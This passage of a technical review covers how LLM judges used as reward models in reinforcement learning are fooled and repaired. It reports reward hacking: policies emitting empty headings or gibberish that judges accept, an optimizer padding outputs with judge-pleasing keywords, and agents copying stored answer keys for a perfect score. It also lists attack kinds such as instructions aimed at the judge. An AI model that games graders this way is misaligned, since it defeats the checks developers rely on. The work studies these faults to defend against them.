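$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

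With $p = 0.80$ and $q = 0.05$, it comes to 0.77. A patch that only made the judge more consistent could therefore appear to raise its accuracy by three percentage points.

The reference scores are also a problem. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model scored the other 39, after being tuned until its scores came within 0.3 of the engineers' on average. For most of the test, a higher score therefore means closer agreement with another model, as Wahi acknowledges.

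While tuning the judge on 15 repositories with human labels, Wahi reached 80% exact agreement (12 of 15), but the same prompt reached 51.9% on all 54. If those 15 were the ones the engineers had scored, the judge matched only about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The prompt may have fitted peculiarities of the 15, or the model's labels for the other 39 may have differed from what engineers would have given.

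### How a judge "improved" without its rubric

In an earlier prototype, Wahi had a second language model rewrite the judge's prompt and kept whichever version came closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without the expected scores, and the software that read its output silently filled in a 3 for every quality. Mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's frequent 4s and 5s. The selection rule therefore kept the new prompt, and only a human check caught the mistake.

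Such a judge would be useless in training because identical scores give GRPO no signal. A developer can catch this fault by counting unreadable outputs and checking whether good work still scores higher than bad work.

In several other incidents in Wahi's report, an optimizer was rewriting the agents' prompts, so the responses were no longer fixed. One judge compared an agent's explanations with a reference and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt to make it open each explanation with a stock passage full of those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not improve.

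Rewording the judge's instructions could not have fixed some of the faults. A data-loading bug marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent's correct objection then counted as an error, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In other runs, agents found stored answer keys, copied them and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contracts. Without access to files, the same system scored 68.1%. The perfect score revealed the cheating because, to pass one of the cases, the agent had to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do.

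### Are instructions advice and output order a constraint?

Wahi concludes from the six rounds that rubric text is advice, which the judge can follow, dilute or ignore, while output order is a constraint, because a judge that must write its rationale first cannot start with the score.

The first half of this claim has better evidence than the six rounds. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a test in which judges were told that one response beats another only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. If each response is better on a different criterion, neither wins, but judges sometimes named a winner anyway. In all 577 cases where they named the same winner after the order was swapped, they chose the response that met more criteria. This count includes only violations of the rule, so it shows which way judges erred but not how often.

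Even the numbers on a scale can affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their descriptions, then converted the scores back to the original scale. If judges relied on the descriptions alone, their scores would have changed no more than they do when the same judge repeats a test. The new numbering affected every judge to some degree.

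Judges' overall verdicts don't always follow their own criterion scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements in which those scores explain only 10% of the variation in one judge's overall verdicts and 74% in another's. This may be why Soumik's rubric had so little effect, since the judge could choose a winner that its own scores did not support. Adding up the criterion scores in code prevents this, although the judge can still get a criterion wrong.

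The position of an instruction can matter too. Wahi added a note telling an agent not to use unavailable file tools. When the note came below an existing order to read a file, it fixed two of four failing cases. Moving it above that order and stating that it took priority fixed all four. With so few cases and two changes at once, this is only weak evidence, but putting a patch ahead of any text it contradicts is easy.

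The claim about output order is weaker. Unless software enforces the order, a request to write the rationale first is an instruction, and judges don't always follow a requested format. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges failed to open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When forced to give an immediate verdict on such pairs, judges mostly chose whichever response came first. Across all the judges tested, swapping the responses reversed the forced verdict in 89.7% of these cases, compared with 47.5% for the verdict reached after writing freely. An early verdict wasn't always final either, since judges opened with one choice and reasoned their way to the other on up to 5.5% of pairs.

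Asking for the rationale before the score doesn't reliably make scores more accurate either. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 gave flawed dialogues an average of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. The order clearly affected the scores, but without human ratings we can't tell which average was more accurate. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) compared ChatGPT's scores with human ratings and found neither order significantly better. Both orders matched the human ratings at least as well as a score without an explanation did, and often better. When the score came first, the later explanation could not have affected it, so the improvement must have come from the instruction to explain.

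Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Wahi's. They found that clear criteria were critical to reliability and that step-by-step reasoning added little once the judge had them. The two results may be compatible, because giving criteria to a judge that has none is a bigger change than rewording an existing rubric.

The order of reasoning and score may also matter less for models that reason privately before writing a visible answer, since some reasoning then comes before the score in any format. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that every tested bias affected judges less when such reasoning was switched on. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no difference between low and medium reasoning effort, but both settings left reasoning on.

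The most direct evidence against a general rule comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared putting the verdict before the critique with putting it after. They tested judges on stored medical and scientific answers, using the majority verdict of three stronger models as the reference. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. They suggest that a mistaken critique can mislead a weaker judge when it comes first. But the verdict-first judges were also more lenient. They recognised more of the criteria that a response had met and rejected fewer of those it had not. A judge can therefore become more accurate on stored responses while giving a policy more unearned credit.

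## What does retraining the judge fix, and what can it break?

Retraining changes a judge through examples rather than instructions. The developer gives the judge responses with the correct verdicts, and a training algorithm adjusts the judge's weights until its verdicts match. This may help when a judge rewards a trick even after being instructed to ignore it, but the result depends heavily on which examples the developer chooses.

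To retrain the judge that gave credit for self-praise in the wine-stain answers, the developer first collects responses that exploit the fault, ideally from a training run, because a policy finds tricks that people don't think of. The developer then writes versions of the same answer that differ only in the suspect feature. The short answer should score 0.3 and the full answer 1.0, with or without the boast. The training set needs all four versions, because if boasts appear only in bad answers, the judge can get every example right by marking down anything boastful.

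The developer then trains the judge on a mix of these examples and ordinary ones, so that it doesn't get worse at routine grading. They test it separately on ordinary responses and on exploits, including kinds not in the training data. The studies below mostly add the suspect feature only to bad responses, which may have side effects.

### Adding worthless answers to the training data

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a training run that collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B was being trained on questions with known answers, and a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each response matched the reference answer. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's outputs were the same heading announcing a thought process, with nothing after it. The judge marked about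 90% of the model's empty responses as correct.

The researchers then tested various judges with ten responses of this kind. Some were blank or a single punctuation mark, and others were stock openings that promise a solution. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

To repair a judge, the researchers started with 160,000 graded responses from earlier research. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it as an incorrect answer. These sentences typically restate the task, for example by saying that we need to find the average of some donations. The training data did not include the ten test responses.

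The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The worst rate is the highest rate that any of the ten responses reached on any of the five question sets. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two graders always agree. The researchers measured it on 500 normal answers they had graded themselves.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst rate | Agreement with people |
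|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on the 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Trained on those plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Most of the fall in the average came before the researchers added any first sentences. The untrained judge also had a different prompt, so training may not explain all of that fall. The effect of the extra data is clearer because the last two judges shared a prompt and a starting model. The extra data cut the worst rate by three quarters. The worst rate matters more than the average because a policy repeats whichever trick works best.

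The repair did little harm to normal grading. The judge's agreement with people fell by 0.01. On VerifyBench, a separate test of judges, its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5%, but on the harder version it rose from 82.5% to 84.4%.

The test responses still closely resembled the training examples. Zhao and colleagues note that misleading cues can also come at the end of a response, where self-praise often appears, but they did not test these. They also did not train a policy against the repaired judge, so it is unclear whether the repair would have kept the original run from failing.

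They also tried changing the prompt. Asking the untrained 7B judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts raised its average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%, but the same change lowered the 72B judge's rate from 66.8% to 50.9%. Deleting the question from the prompt cut the 72B judge's rate from 87.6% to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems. The researchers suspect that a large judge solves the problem itself and compares its solution with the reference answer, overlooking the response. It can't do this without the question. But on more varied questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and for these a judge often needs to see the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

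### Training a judge to reason past a bias

Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge answers yes or no immediately. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes out its reasoning before picking the better of two responses. They covered twelve biases, including length, attractive formatting, confident tone and flattery.

Their training data started from existing pairs of a good and a bad response. For style biases, GPT-4o wrote more bad responses that looked plausible, contained subtle errors and strongly displayed one of the features. GPT-4o then checked that the good response was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of new examples that failed this check.

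The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per bias. GRPO then trained the judge itself, where it would usually train a policy. The judge wrote several assessments of each pair of responses. Each assessment received a reward of 1 for picking the right response and a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the required format. The judge's reasoning did not affect the reward.

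To measure the result, the researchers took pairs of responses that people had already compared and edited each pair to test for a bias. For most biases, they rewrote the bad response to add the feature the bias favors and the good response to weaken it. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of the judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after this change.

| Training | Bias sensitivity |
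|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| Imitation only | 26.4% |
| Imitation and GRPO, without the biased examples | 20.7% |
| GRPO only, with the biased examples | 12.7% |
| Imitation and GRPO, with the biased examples | 10.8% |

Imitation alone barely helped. Training with the biased examples roughly halved the sensitivity that remained after ordinary training. On four general tests of judges, the judge trained with these examples scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than the one trained without them, but it still beat the untrained model on all four.

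Zhou and colleagues also retrained judges that output a single number and no text. For these they used a contrastive loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the judge's score for the good response, $s^-$ its score for the ordinary bad one, and each $\tilde{s}_i$ its score for a bad response with a planted feature. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly score differences affect the loss. The loss is small only when the good response outscores all the others. With Qwen2.5-7B, bias sensitivity fell from 33.3% under a standard loss to 12.2%. Most of this drop came from the biased examples, since adding them to the standard loss lowered bias sensitivity to 14.4%, while the contrastive loss without them left it at 30.4%.

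Retraining may not protect a judge against tricks that its training examples don't imitate. *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) built its bad examples without new labelling, by pairing a request with a fluent answer to a similar but different request. The retrained judge's average accuracy on the five parts of LLMBar rose from 39.7% to 57.2%. But its accuracy fell from 71.5% to 69.0% on the part made of ordinary comparisons, and from 48.9% to 39.4% on an adversarial part with answers written by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that their borrowed answers did not reproduce GPT-4's distinctive style.

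### A separate model that checks the verdict

Developers who use a closed commercial model as their judge usually can't retrain it freely. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, leave the judge unchanged and train a second model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to review its verdicts. The detector reads the responses and the judge's choice, then writes an analysis that ends by stating whether the choice was biased. If it finds no bias, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the judge reads the analysis and decides again, and the cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a maximum number of rounds.

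The researchers built 500 pairs of test items for each of four biases. Each pair has a clean version and a version designed to mislead:

- For verbosity, both answers to a mathematics problem show their working in the clean version. In the biased version, the correct answer is only the final number, while the wrong one keeps its working.
- For position, the two answers swap places.
- For bandwagon bias, a false statement claims that 90% of people prefer the worse answer.
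- For sentiment, GPT-4o rewrites the correct option in a sad or frustrated tone and the wrong ones in a cheerful tone.

A verdict counts as biased if the judge was right on the clean version and wrong on the other. To produce training examples, the researchers had a stronger reasoning model analyse a judge's verdicts and kept only the analyses whose conclusions matched this definition. They then fine-tuned detectors of four sizes on the remaining analyses, about 1,670 in total.

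The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the average accuracy of the eight judges tested on biased items by 37.2 percentage points for verbosity, 9.9 for bandwagon bias and 8.5 for sentiment. For position bias, the rate at which judges chose correctly in both orders of the answers rose by 7.2 points. The weakest judges gained most. On verbosity, Llama-3.1-8B went from 20.2% to 92.0%, while GPT-4o went from 71.6% to 91.2%.

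Much of GPT-4o's gain came from the detector's reasons. When the detector flagged a verdict as biased without giving reasons, GPT-4o's accuracy on verbosity reached 76.4%. However, the detector can't force a judge to change its verdict, and larger judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept biased verdicts after a warning more often than smaller ones.

The large gain on verbosity also depends on an extreme test, in which the judge compares a bare number with a paragraph of wrong working. On LLMBar, the same detector raised the judges' average accuracy only from 68.1% to 69.1%. The 14-billion-parameter detector raised it to 79.2%, so the method can work outside its own test items, but the smaller detector's gain on verbosity is a poor guide to how well it will do there.

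### Learning the opposite bias

Yang and colleagues also trained a detector that output only a label, with no written analysis. It did well on the original test, but its accuracy dropped to zero on a new verbosity test they built, in which the longer answer was always correct. The longer answer had always been wrong in its training data, so it had apparently learned to favor shorter answers. The detector trained on written analyses kept most of its accuracy.

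Zhou and colleagues' 2026 results show signs of the same problem. Their retrained reasoning judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the pairs with planted biases. For the scoring judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 75.5% and 80.5%. A judge that ignored the planted features should do about equally well on both sets. Part of the difference may come from filtering, because the researchers dropped many altered pairs on which a strong judge no longer agreed with the human label. But judges that had begun to treat the features as evidence of a bad answer would also produce this pattern. The test can't show whether this happened with stylistic features, because it never adds them to the better response.

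If that is what happened, a policy could score higher by being curt, plainly formatted or needlessly hesitant. The test would reveal this shortcut if it included good responses that are long or confident. Adding such responses to the training data would remove it.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

None of these studies trained a policy against its repaired judge. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did so in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, and the retrained judge failed where the original had not.

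They worked with mathematics problems. A program first compared the policy's answer with the reference. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject correct answers written in an unfamiliar form, such as 45° for π/4. An LLM judge therefore reviewed every answer the program rejected.

The judge was a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The researchers collected a stronger model's answers to 1,000 questions and had GPT-4o grade them. The judge assessed the same answers repeatedly, and the researchers fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own assessments that agreed with GPT-4o. On answers the program had rejected, the judge's precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) rose from 68% to 73%, and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 49% to 62%.

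The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each judge, using GPT-4o for the reference judgement. With the original judge, the proxy reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment, and the best version of the policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the program alone. With the fine-tuned judge, the proxy reward rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment fell steeply. The policy was submitting either a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish. Its best version, from before the collapse, averaged only 55.6%.

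The fine-tuned judge failed in two further runs. In one, which used science questions, the best version of the policy scored 35.9% on a difficult benchmark, down from 36.4% before training.

Huang and colleagues next attacked the judges directly with thirteen kinds of bad answers to 471 problems. The table shows how often each judge accepted six of those kinds. The last column is for xVerify-3B, a fine-tuned judge that gives its verdict without reasoning.

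| Kind of bad answer | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading opening | 21.7% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Answer explanation | 25.5% | 27.6% | 1.1% |
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% | 0.2% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Web or formatting code | 13.6% | 15.5% | 0.6% |
| Instructions to the judge | 5.3% | 16.1% | 0.4% |

The original judge was already easy to fool, so robustness does not explain why it survived training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the judge's faults. In the gibberish row, fine-tuning halved the acceptance rate, yet gibberish was one of the two tricks that the policy went on to use. Such tests can mislead because the acceptance rate is an average over many strings, and a policy needs only one that works.

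It is less certain that fine-tuning caused the failure. The researchers compared policy training with the original and fine-tuned judges on only one set of problems, and the judges' prompts may also have differed. In the accuracy tests, the original judge saw only the two answers, while the fine-tuned judge also saw the question, as it did when the policy exploited it. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that including the question can make a judge much easier to fool.

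Fine-tuning does not always end this way either. With General-Verifier, another fine-tuned judge that reasons and sees the question, a policy reached 60.6% on a second set of training problems, compared with 58.7% with the program alone and 55.5% with the judge that failed.

### How accuracy can rise while a hole opens

A judge's measured accuracy is an average over the responses in the test. If $p_k$ is the share of responses of kind $k$ and $a_k$ is the judge's accuracy on them, then

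$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k p_k a_k$$

Suppose one stored response in 10,000 is gibberish. Retraining raises the judge's accuracy on everything else from 90% to 93% but raises its false-positive rate on gibberish from 20% to 100%. The extra errors on gibberish lower measured accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points, so it still rises by almost 3 points overall.

During training, the policy changes how often it produces each kind of response. The damage from an exploit depends on how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. If the judge accepts all gibberish, then once half the responses are gibberish, half of all responses earn a reward they don't deserve.

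Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning examples came from a competent model's attempts at real problems, which would rarely include gibberish or a lone symbol. Training therefore did little to teach the judge to reject such answers. Zhao and colleagues included 20,000 worthless answers in training to teach this, which may be why their judge became more accurate and harder to fool than the untrained one.

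Zhou and colleagues also found that existing judges with similar accuracy can differ in robustness. Two scoring judges based on Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy on unaltered pairs (83.1% and 83.0%), but their bias sensitivity was 23.3% and 11.4%. They found more bias in four fine-tuned judges that write out their verdicts (23.9% to 42.4%) than in general models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.2%). This doesn't show that fine-tuning increased bias, because the fine-tuned judges were much smaller. One of them, Selene, had a bias sensitivity of 23.9%, compared with 31.6% for an untuned Llama model of the same size.

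### Why some judges without reasoning resisted

xVerify-3B also held up in training. Its reward never differed from GPT-4o's assessment by more than 0.004, and the policy was still improving at the end of the run. Size probably doesn't explain its resistance to the attacks, since a version with only 0.5 billion parameters accepted at most 0.4% of the bad answers in the table.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, when a judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, a misleading response can steer that reasoning towards acceptance. Second, training a judge only to separate right answers from wrong ones may teach it to ignore irrelevant wording, whereas training it to write whole assessments gives it more chances to pick up accidental patterns.

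Zhao and colleagues' 7B judge had a higher false-positive rate when they asked it to reason, which fits the first explanation. But their 72B judge accepted two thirds of the worthless responses when it gave its verdicts without reasoning, so an immediate verdict is not enough protection. xVerify's training data may matter as much as its output format.

The advantage may also be limited to checking a short answer against a reference. In Zhou and colleagues' open-ended comparisons, scoring judges with ordinary training were highly sensitive to bias even though they wrote no reasoning. The generative judge's final sensitivity to bias was 14.3% when it was first trained on verdicts alone, and between 10.8% and 14.1% when it was first trained on written reasoning, depending on which model supplied the examples. A rubric judge's task is closer to these comparisons than to matching a number, because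 it has to decide whether a long answer is thorough or merely padded.

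## Which repair does better on the same task, and at what cost?

Most studies of judge bias test either an instruction or a trained repair. *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, by researchers at Capital One, tests both on the same items with three judges: Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and Google's smaller open model Gemma 4 26B.

The instruction describes one bias and tells the judge to disregard it. The trained repair is an 8-billion-parameter detector, built by Yang and colleagues, that reviews a verdict and gives the judge a written analysis to use in reconsidering it. In the self-critique condition, the judge writes that analysis itself, without extra training.

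### Warnings, self-critique and a trained detector

The test covers seven biases with 500 items each. Four of the sets come from Yang and colleagues, and the detector's training covered those four biases. The Capital One researchers built the other three, for false authority, confident tone and formatting. They had a language model add the relevant feature to the wrong answer and remove it from the correct one. In one item, the question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cites an invented 2021 paper as evidence that phones die.

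The table averages the results of the three judges. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, except for position, where they are the percentage of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders.

| Bias | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 72.9 |
| Majority opinion | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
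| Sentiment | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| False authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Confident tone | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 92.5 |

Warnings barely changed the judges' accuracy on verbosity. Claude went from 94.0% to 95.2%, gpt-oss from 95.0% to 94.4%, and Gemma from 76.4% to 75.4%. The largest change, Claude's, was six items out of 500. On formatting, all three judges did slightly worse with the warning. Differences this small mean little, since Claude's position score with self-critique varied between 91.2% and 92.6% across three tests with nearly the same prompts.

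Against false authority, by contrast, the warning raised Gemma from 51.0%, about what guessing would give, to 74.8%, Claude from 78.8% to 90.6%, and gpt-oss from 71.2% to 82.8%. A likely reason is that a judge can disregard a citation once warned. In the verbosity items, the correct answer is a bare number and the wrong one shows its working, so a judge that disregards length still has to solve the problem.

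Self-critique beat the standard prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except gpt-oss on position. Some gains were only a few items, but Gemma's accuracy on verbosity rose by 15.2 points. The extra reasoning alone does not seem to explain the gains. Claude's verbosity score rose only from 94.0% to 94.8% when the researchers asked it to look for "any systematic bias", but reached 98.6% when they named the bias. It reached 97.8% when they defined all seven biases without saying which applied, so a developer who doesn't know which bias is at work could list the likely ones.

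On false authority, self-critique did worse than the warning for every judge. Claude got 106 items wrong with the standard prompt. Self-critique corrected 28 of them and the warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, and Claude chose the answer that the paper documented a link with vaccination. In its critique, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent but still judged its verdict unbiased, because that answer addressed the question more directly. The critique prompt's instruction to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased may have encouraged this.

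The detector beat the warning on verbosity with all three judges. On the three biases it wasn't trained on, it made the judge worse in five of the nine combinations of judge and bias, by 2.6 points or less, all on formatting or confident tone. It helped every judge with false authority, but less than the warning did.

The detector's worst result was on position bias, which it was trained to detect. Consistency fell for all three judges, and Gemma's dropped from 83.7% to 60.4%. Yang and colleagues took the training examples for position bias from GPT-4o's verdicts, and newer judges may make different mistakes. The detector also reviews only one answer order at a time, so it can lead a judge to change one of two matching verdicts.

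These results provide little evidence about retraining a judge's own weights, because the detector only advises a judge whose weights stay the same. The researchers also expect a detector trained on the three new biases to do better on them. As in Zhou and colleagues' tests of style, the invented citations appear only in wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the warning made judges reject every answer with a citation.

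The researchers also didn't train a policy with any of these repairs. They tested only the judges' verdicts, mostly on questions with a clear right answer.

### Prompted judges against fine-tuned ones

Yang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B, with and without a warning, to two fine-tuned judges. One of these judges, from the company Skywork, is a version of Llama-3.1-70B.

On verbosity, the unmodified model was right on 56.2% of items, the warned model on 57.6% and Skywork's judge on 59.2%. On sentiment, Skywork's judge was right on only 61.4%, compared with 86.1% for the unmodified model. The other fine-tuned judge, Prometheus 2, chose the correct answer on only 1.4% of the items that claimed a majority preferred the wrong one. Their developers trained both judges for grading in general, without targeting these biases, and that kind of fine-tuning evidently does not replace training on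 examples of the specific bias.

He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick as a judge for the exact task it would perform, checking responses against a rubric. Human experts marked whether responses met each criterion and explained why, and the judge first learned to imitate these assessments on about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding the judge for the share of criteria on which it agreed with the experts.

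The researchers then measured agreement with experts on separate data, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge accepts or rejects too much.

| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, prompted | 0.515 |
| After imitating experts | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, prompted | 0.723 |

The prompted and retrained versions of Maverick used the same instructions, so the gain of 0.213 came from the change in weights. But the prompt asked only for a yes or no on each criterion, with no warnings, definitions or request for evidence, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain a better prompt could have achieved.

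He and colleagues also trained a policy against each version of Maverick and report that the prompted judge was easier to exploit. Their evidence is a single pair of responses to a parent who asks for a dragon-themed party invitation containing only five exclamation marks. The policy trained against the prompted judge writes an invitation, counts its exclamation marks, and then produces one "final" rewrite after another. The policy trained against the retrained judge writes one clean invitation, but it uses ten exclamation marks.

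This pair could matter for comparing the repairs. He and colleagues had added a criterion against verbose self-evaluation to their rubrics. If both runs used that criterion, it failed with the prompted judge and worked with the retrained one. They don't say whether both did, and one example could not settle the comparison anyway.

### Replacing the judge

A developer can often get a better judge by switching to a stronger model instead. In the last row of the table, o3-mini without further training matched the judge that He and colleagues had trained on about 19,000 prompts.

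How much a newer model helps depends on the bias. On Yang and colleagues' verbosity items, the detector raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 56.2% to 94.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, scored 94.0% with the standard prompt alone. On the sentiment items, Opus scored 86.4%, almost the same as Llama without the detector. The two studies may have worded their prompts differently, so small differences between their scores are not meaningful.

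Stronger models also keep some biases. Zhou and colleagues found that planted features reversed 10.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts overall, and attractive formatting reversed 22.1%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 12.3% overall and 30.5% for longer wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter judge that Zhou and colleagues retrained was about as resistant to bias, at 10.8%, but it judged only 72.1% of the unaltered pairs correctly, compared with 83.9% for Claude.

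Revising the prompt can be a better use of money than switching to a larger model. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested judges on 1,753 items in which the best of four responses had to receive the highest score. GPT-5.4 was 71.7% accurate when it scored each response once. Adding one sentence about what mattered for that type of question raised accuracy to 74.7% at almost no cost, mostly through better results in mathematics.

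Averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 gave 81.5% accuracy at five times the price. GPT-5.4 mini, with eight scores and the extra sentence, was equally accurate at about a quarter of that price. Much of the benefit of averaging came from breaking ties, which counted as errors. With the full model, averaging cut ties from 20.4% of items to 4.5%. Averaging therefore helps with coarse or noisy scores, but not with bias.

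### Data, compute and delay

The table compares what each repair requires.

| Repair | Before first use | For each judgement | Possible with closed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A few sentences | A slightly longer prompt | Yes |
| Self-critique | Two extra prompts | Up to three calls instead of one | Yes |
| External detector | Examples and training of a small model | A detector call, plus a new verdict if it objects | Yes |
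| Retrained judge | Labelled examples and training | No extra calls | Usually not |
| Stronger judge | A check of the new model | The new model's price | Yes |

Training can take fairly little compute. Yang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter detector on about 1,670 examples with four H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. Zhou and colleagues used eight A100s, an older type. *RubriX* (2026) describes a small rubric judge that took 2.8 hours to train on one H100. Human labels can cost far more than the compute, as they did for He and colleagues, who needed an expert opinion on every criterion. Zhou and colleagues avoided most of that expense by having GPT-4o write and check their biased examples.

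Retraining a judge doesn't change the compute needed to run it, whereas self-critique adds judge calls at every training step. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), for example, each step had 64 prompts with 8 responses each, and rubrics averaged 11.5 criteria, which made 5,888 judge calls. Judging took about 60 of the step's 115 seconds. Self-critique on every verdict could raise the number of calls to 17,664. If judging time also tripled, each step would take about 235 seconds, roughly twice as long.

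The actual delay could be shorter, because judge calls can run in parallel. *EvoRubrics* (2026) reports a method that quadrupled the judge calls and trained a second role, yet increased training time by only 78%. Judging also takes a smaller share of some runs. In a controlled comparison in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), a judge added 22.6% to training time.

Elapsed time can understate the compute a judge adds. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that adding gpt-oss-120b as a judge increased training time by a third, from 8.8 to 11.7 hours. It also required a fifth GPU, so total GPU time rose by about two thirds.

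Extra calls to a judge behind a paid interface cost money. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 cost between $10.70 and $27.20 per 1,000 items in October 2026, with a typical wait of 7 to 10 seconds. At those prices, judging 320,000 responses once would cost roughly $3,400 to $8,700. The items were complete multi-step tasks, so short answers would be cheaper. Yang and colleagues report that their detector adds a wait of 6.6 seconds and a cost of $0.0024 per item, or about $760 for 320,000 responses.

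Training a small judge can be worthwhile if the judge has to run very often. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a lightweight probe with a judge that generates text. Over a training run, judging took 8,046 seconds with the probe and 84,662 seconds with the text-generating judge. RubriX needs about 28 milliseconds per judgement once it has processed a rubric. If the rubric is edited, it has to process the changed text again, which takes between a tenth of a second and about four seconds, so text patches remain quick even with this kind of judge.

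The delay from retraining matters most when a policy is already exploiting the judge. A warning added to the judge's prompt takes effect at the next call. RubriX took 2.8 hours to train, and at 115 seconds per step, a policy would go through about 88 more updates in that time. Collecting examples and testing the retrained judge would take longer still. The developer can pause the run or use a warning until the retrained judge is ready.

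### Testing the repair and comparing old scores

Retraining can damage a judge's performance on unrelated rubrics, so it needs wider testing than a prompt revision does. But a revised prompt can also fit the examples used to tune it too closely. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 texts by hand and repeatedly revised a DeepSeek judge's prompt to match those labels. The judge's agreement with the hand labels (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.555 on those texts but 0.350 on 108 others. Kimi K3, given the same final prompt, scored 0.712 and 0.711. The second set is small, but the researchers would have missed DeepSeek's drop if they had tested only on the texts used for tuning.

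Any repair also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge assesses two versions of a model. They no longer cancel if the judge changes in between. Revising the prompt or rubric can cause this as easily as retraining can, and one of the examples of judge drift in *Who Drifted* (2026) is the same model given a stricter prompt. To compare results from before and after a repair, a developer needs to keep the earlier responses and rescore them with the new judge.

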